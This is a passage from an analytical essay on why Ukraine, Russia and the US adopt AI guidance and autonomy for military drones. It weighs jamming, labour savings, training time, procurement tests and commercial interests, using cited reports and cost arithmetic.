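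Ukrainians mostly cite jamming as the reason for autonomy in the drones themselves. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the ministry again gives jammed and spoofed navigation as a reason for putting computers on mid-range attack drones, and that the ministry says these computers also help tell real equipment from decoys. The KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) recommends prioritizing navigation and terminal guidance modules that keep working under electronic warfare, and notes that a human still makes the decisions in most military AI.

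Kirichenko (2024) interviewed and quoted people with a wider range of motives in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*. Fedir Martynov of the drone maker TAF Drones wanted to overcome Russian jamming entirely. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defense minister, mentioned both jamming and the chance to control drones from a safer distance. A pilot with the call sign Lexus feared that Russia would field fully autonomous drones first. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College made the clearest argument for speed. He thought that whichever side used AI to acquire a target first would have an advantage.

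Russian developers also advertise resistance to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they announced in May 2025 that they had begun mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator chooses it. Kirichenko describes Russia as trying to remove drone operators from combat altogether. Russia could want this to protect or save pilots as well as to beat jammers.

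Some users value AI software because it helps pilots spot targets, a benefit separate from speed or a secure link. Someone quoted in a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukraine's forces use AI was pleased that the software could detect a target a kilometer away that the pilot might miss, and mark it with a little square. A pilot watching a grainy analog picture could use that help even with unlimited time and a perfect connection.

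Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting is hard to reconcile with the view that people are too slow to approve attacks. The rule, which requires a person to verify the target, was still in force in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. If Ukraine thought that waiting for human approval was losing it the war, it would have a strong reason to drop the requirement. It may be keeping the rule for political reasons, though. Lushenko warned that Ukraine could lose international legitimacy, and with it American support, if its software attacked the wrong people.

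### Taking soldiers out of combat

Ukrainian officers and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that their long-term aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat and replace them with machines. CSIS calls this goal an "existential necessity". Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukraine has too little time and too few instructors to train replacements.

The goal guides what commanders buy, but in early 2025 it was not yet a written strategy. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* attributes the lack of a long-term plan to limited management capacity in government and politicians' inexperience with war. Without such a plan, the focus was on immediate tactical solutions. The goal may therefore explain the general direction of buying better than it explains any particular purchase.

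Taking soldiers out of combat also doesn't require much autonomy. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived drove back behind Ukrainian lines. People controlled all of them remotely, so the attack needed many operators, though it may have spared infantrymen.

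The labor motive combines three aims: to lose fewer soldiers, to use fewer people for each strike and to rely on less skilled people. Remote control can achieve the first, as at Lyptsi, but the other two depend more on software.

### Fewer drones and shorter training

According to CSIS, guided drones can often do in one or two attempts what otherwise takes eight or nine. If a crew of four needs 15 minutes per attempt, cutting eight attempts to two reduces the labor from eight person-hours to two, a saving of three-quarters with the same size crew.

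The figures nearly follow from the success rates that CSIS reports, so they are not separate evidence. A crew that succeeds 12 percent of the time needs 8.3 drones per success on average, and one that succeeds 75 percent of the time needs 1.3. Underestimating the unguided success rate would therefore inflate the savings. The table uses a $350 drone and a $100 guidance module, and leaves out explosives and wages.

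| | Success rate | Drones per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unguided, CSIS's range for ordinary missions** | 12% | 8.3 | about $2,900 |
| **Unguided, Jajcay's team** | 43% | 2.3 | about $810 |
| **Guided, CSIS's range** | 75% | 1.3 | about $600 |

Guidance saves seven drones and about $2,300 per success compared with an ordinary mission in the CSIS interviews, but only one drone and about $210 compared with Jajcay's team. It still pays for itself in the second case, but an army would have much less reason to adopt it quickly. If jamming caused most of the misses, the wish to save labor and money is partly a response to lost links.

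Shorter training is a more independent motive for autonomy. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas they once needed extensive flight practice. For example, if a unit has to replace 20 pilots a month, shortening the course from a month to a day cuts the average number of people in training from about 20 to less than one, leaving about 20 more people for other work.

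The half-hour figure probably applies only to the automated functions. A pilot using VGI-9 still flies to the target area by hand, and target lock is little use to a new pilot who can't keep the drone in the air long enough to find a target. Drone schools teach both manual and automated flight. ZIR, which makes a targeting kit, says operators can learn its basics in a day and get better with practice.

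A shortage of skilled drone pilots can look like a need for faster-than-human reactions. If a beginner misses a turning vehicle that an expert would hit, software may fix the problem, but so would more practice. In that case, the army lacks time to train its pilots, but the fight is not too fast for a skilled human.

### One operator for several drones

Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets drones coordinate. Its chief executive, Serhiy Kupriienko, told reporters that managing 10 to 20 drones is nearly impossible without automation, and that AI makes it possible to manage hundreds. Kupriienko sells such software, but the difficulty of managing 10 to 20 drones without automation is easy to believe, since one person can barely fly a single FPV drone.

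How many drones one pilot can handle depends on how much of each flight needs the pilot's attention. A drone flying 10 kilometers at 25 meters per second is in the air for 400 seconds. If the software takes over only for the last 500 meters, it frees the pilot for 20 seconds, or 5 percent of the flight, which is too little to fly a second drone. If the software also handles the route and the pilot needs 40 seconds to find and confirm a target, one pilot could in theory serve ten drones that arrive one after another.

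Yet on small attack drones, Ukraine has concentrated on automating the final dive. This suggests that hitting the target was more urgent than reducing the number of pilots, although the dive may also have been easier to automate. The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, plans to automate takeoff and landing last.

Automation can also move work elsewhere. An operator of the long-range Lyutyi drone told CSIS that unknown analysts use satellite images and radar data to prepare a minute-by-minute flight plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted by Kirichenko, points out that people will still have to repair and relaunch autonomous drones. Nobody has published a count of the labor saved that includes these people.

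The largest documented labor saving comes from office software rather than drones. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company whose software transcribes and analyzes intercepted Russian calls, estimates that the software cuts the human labor involved by 99 percent. The figure is the founder's own, but the motive to save labor should be strongest in long, dull work like transcription.

### What buyers test before they pay

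Ukraine started small when it began buying 10,000 AI drones in 2024. A Reuters story in the Christian Science Monitor reported that by that November the guidance company NORDA Dynamics had sold drone makers more than 15,000 copies of its software, but that Ukraine said it could build 4 million drones a year.

By 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems that use AI or computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 companies were making AI drones. The government's online marketplace for military technology offered 46 AI products. The defense ministry aims to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

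The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but it gives no starting number. If guided strikes were 1 percent of the 105,800 strikes Ukraine recorded in January, a tenfold increase would make them about 5 percent of June's total. If they were 5 percent in January, they would be about 26 percent in June. Guidance has clearly spread fast, but pilots may still be steering most drones all the way to the target.

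The best evidence of what Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wants from guidance is a test it held before recommending products for purchase. The ministry describes the rules in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to be larger than 10 inches, carry at least 2 kilograms and fly 2 kilometers. It then had to lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to score two hits, and six passed.

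The result suggests that the products work under test conditions. If every drone had a 50 percent chance of hitting on each attempt, the probability that at least six of the seven companies would pass would be about 6 percent. But three attempts are too few to distinguish a product that hits 75 percent of the time from one that hits 95 percent, and the ministry doesn't mention smoke, camouflage or other vehicles nearby.

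The published rules include no jammer, no limit on reaction time and no minimum number of drones per operator, but they fit some motives better than others. A pilot with hands off the controls has the same influence on the drone as one whose link is jammed, so the ministry could test the response to a lost link without using a jammer. The 500-meter minimum also puts the lock-on beyond the range of a portable jammer. A parked vehicle would have been enough to test flight without a link, so the moving target suggests a second concern, that moving vehicles are hard to hit when video is delayed or pilots are inexperienced.

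The ministry does not describe asking one person to fly several drones, as a buyer who wanted to use fewer pilots would have done. It also does not describe making the vehicle swerve at the last moment or comparing the software with a skilled pilot, as a buyer worried about reaction speed would have done.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance contests reveal less about its motives. The first contest included no jamming in its scored missions, and its combined score doesn't show whether soldiers rated a drone highly for quick reactions or for easy handling. The contests' emphasis on industrial capacity makes more sense for a military that wants many cheap drones soon than for one trying to beat human reaction time.

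### Companies and services with something to gain

Governments and companies would benefit from more autonomy even if it helped soldiers only a little. Putting a $100 module on each of the roughly 2.4 million drones that Ukraine used in 2025 would cost $240 million a year. Split among 200 companies, that would average $1.2 million each, a large sum for a small start-up.

Foreign companies also want combat experience. Martynov told Kirichenko that American firms had asked about testing armed drones in Ukraine, and he called its battlefield "the proving ground". The German company Quantum Systems donated a few reconnaissance drones in 2022 and later had more than 500 in Ukraine. It plans to train its target recognition software on Ukrainian data.

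Battlefield data may be worth more to a company than the first sale. Martynov said that a shortage of training footage held back his company's guidance more than the algorithms did. Ukraine lets approved developers train their software on its recordings, including 5 million labeled battlefield images. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that the country set up one training environment with the American software company Palantir. A company with access can use the data to improve products for other customers, so it has a reason to promote AI weapons in Ukraine even at a low profit.

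Military institutions have interests of their own. In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon was using too little autonomy and recommended changing how the services set requirements to create a "mission capability pull", meaning more demand from the services for technology that already existed. The board blamed the low demand on poor design, weak coordination and operators' lack of trust. It may have been right, but its recommendation is poor evidence that combat had already created demand for autonomy.

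The Pentagon's later roadmap opens its chapter on autonomy with the need to preserve American technological superiority. A service with that goal will invest in autonomy because rivals might, regardless of jamming or the speed of combat. In 2017, the Pentagon requested about $4.2 billion for all uncrewed systems. Ten years later, it requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, nearly 13 times as much without adjusting for inflation. Jamming in Ukraine was a good argument for the increase, but American forces were not losing thousands of drones a month to jammers.

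Stories about the future can also influence budgets. Bächle and Bareis note that security officials use invented scenarios to make actual decisions, and that the term "autonomous weapon" is vague enough to leave much to the imagination. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap includes a set of fictional missions near the beginning, before it describes what existing machines can do, though its planners added that these missions were not requirements.

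### Do combat units reject what doesn't work?

Defenders of the military explanations can reply that soldiers at war won't tolerate a useless product, whatever its maker's interests. Skydio's experience supports them. After soldiers complained about jamming and lost faith in the X2, company teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and developed a new model, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. The complaints led Skydio to improve both the radio link and the drone's autonomy. Ukraine has received about a thousand X10Ds.

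Ukraine's points system strengthens such feedback because units that earn points for strikes can choose their own equipment. The United States has nothing comparable at the same scale. Columbia's school of public policy, SIPA (2026), found in a report for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that the American services buy drones without central coordination, acquire redundant models and fail to get money to the units that would use the drones. It recommended a single marketplace, training so that operators can give useful feedback, and parts of Ukraine's points system. Until something like that exists, the American services can keep buying a poor product much longer than Ukrainian units would.

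Even in Ukraine, soldiers can choose only among the products on offer, and they may keep a product for a different reason than the one it was bought for. Units might keep a module bought to resist jamming, for example, because it lets beginners hit moving trucks. The ministry's plan to put AI on every front-line drone would make soldiers' choices even weaker evidence. Crews could no longer order a cheaper model without the software, so sales figures would no longer show whether they would have chosen it.
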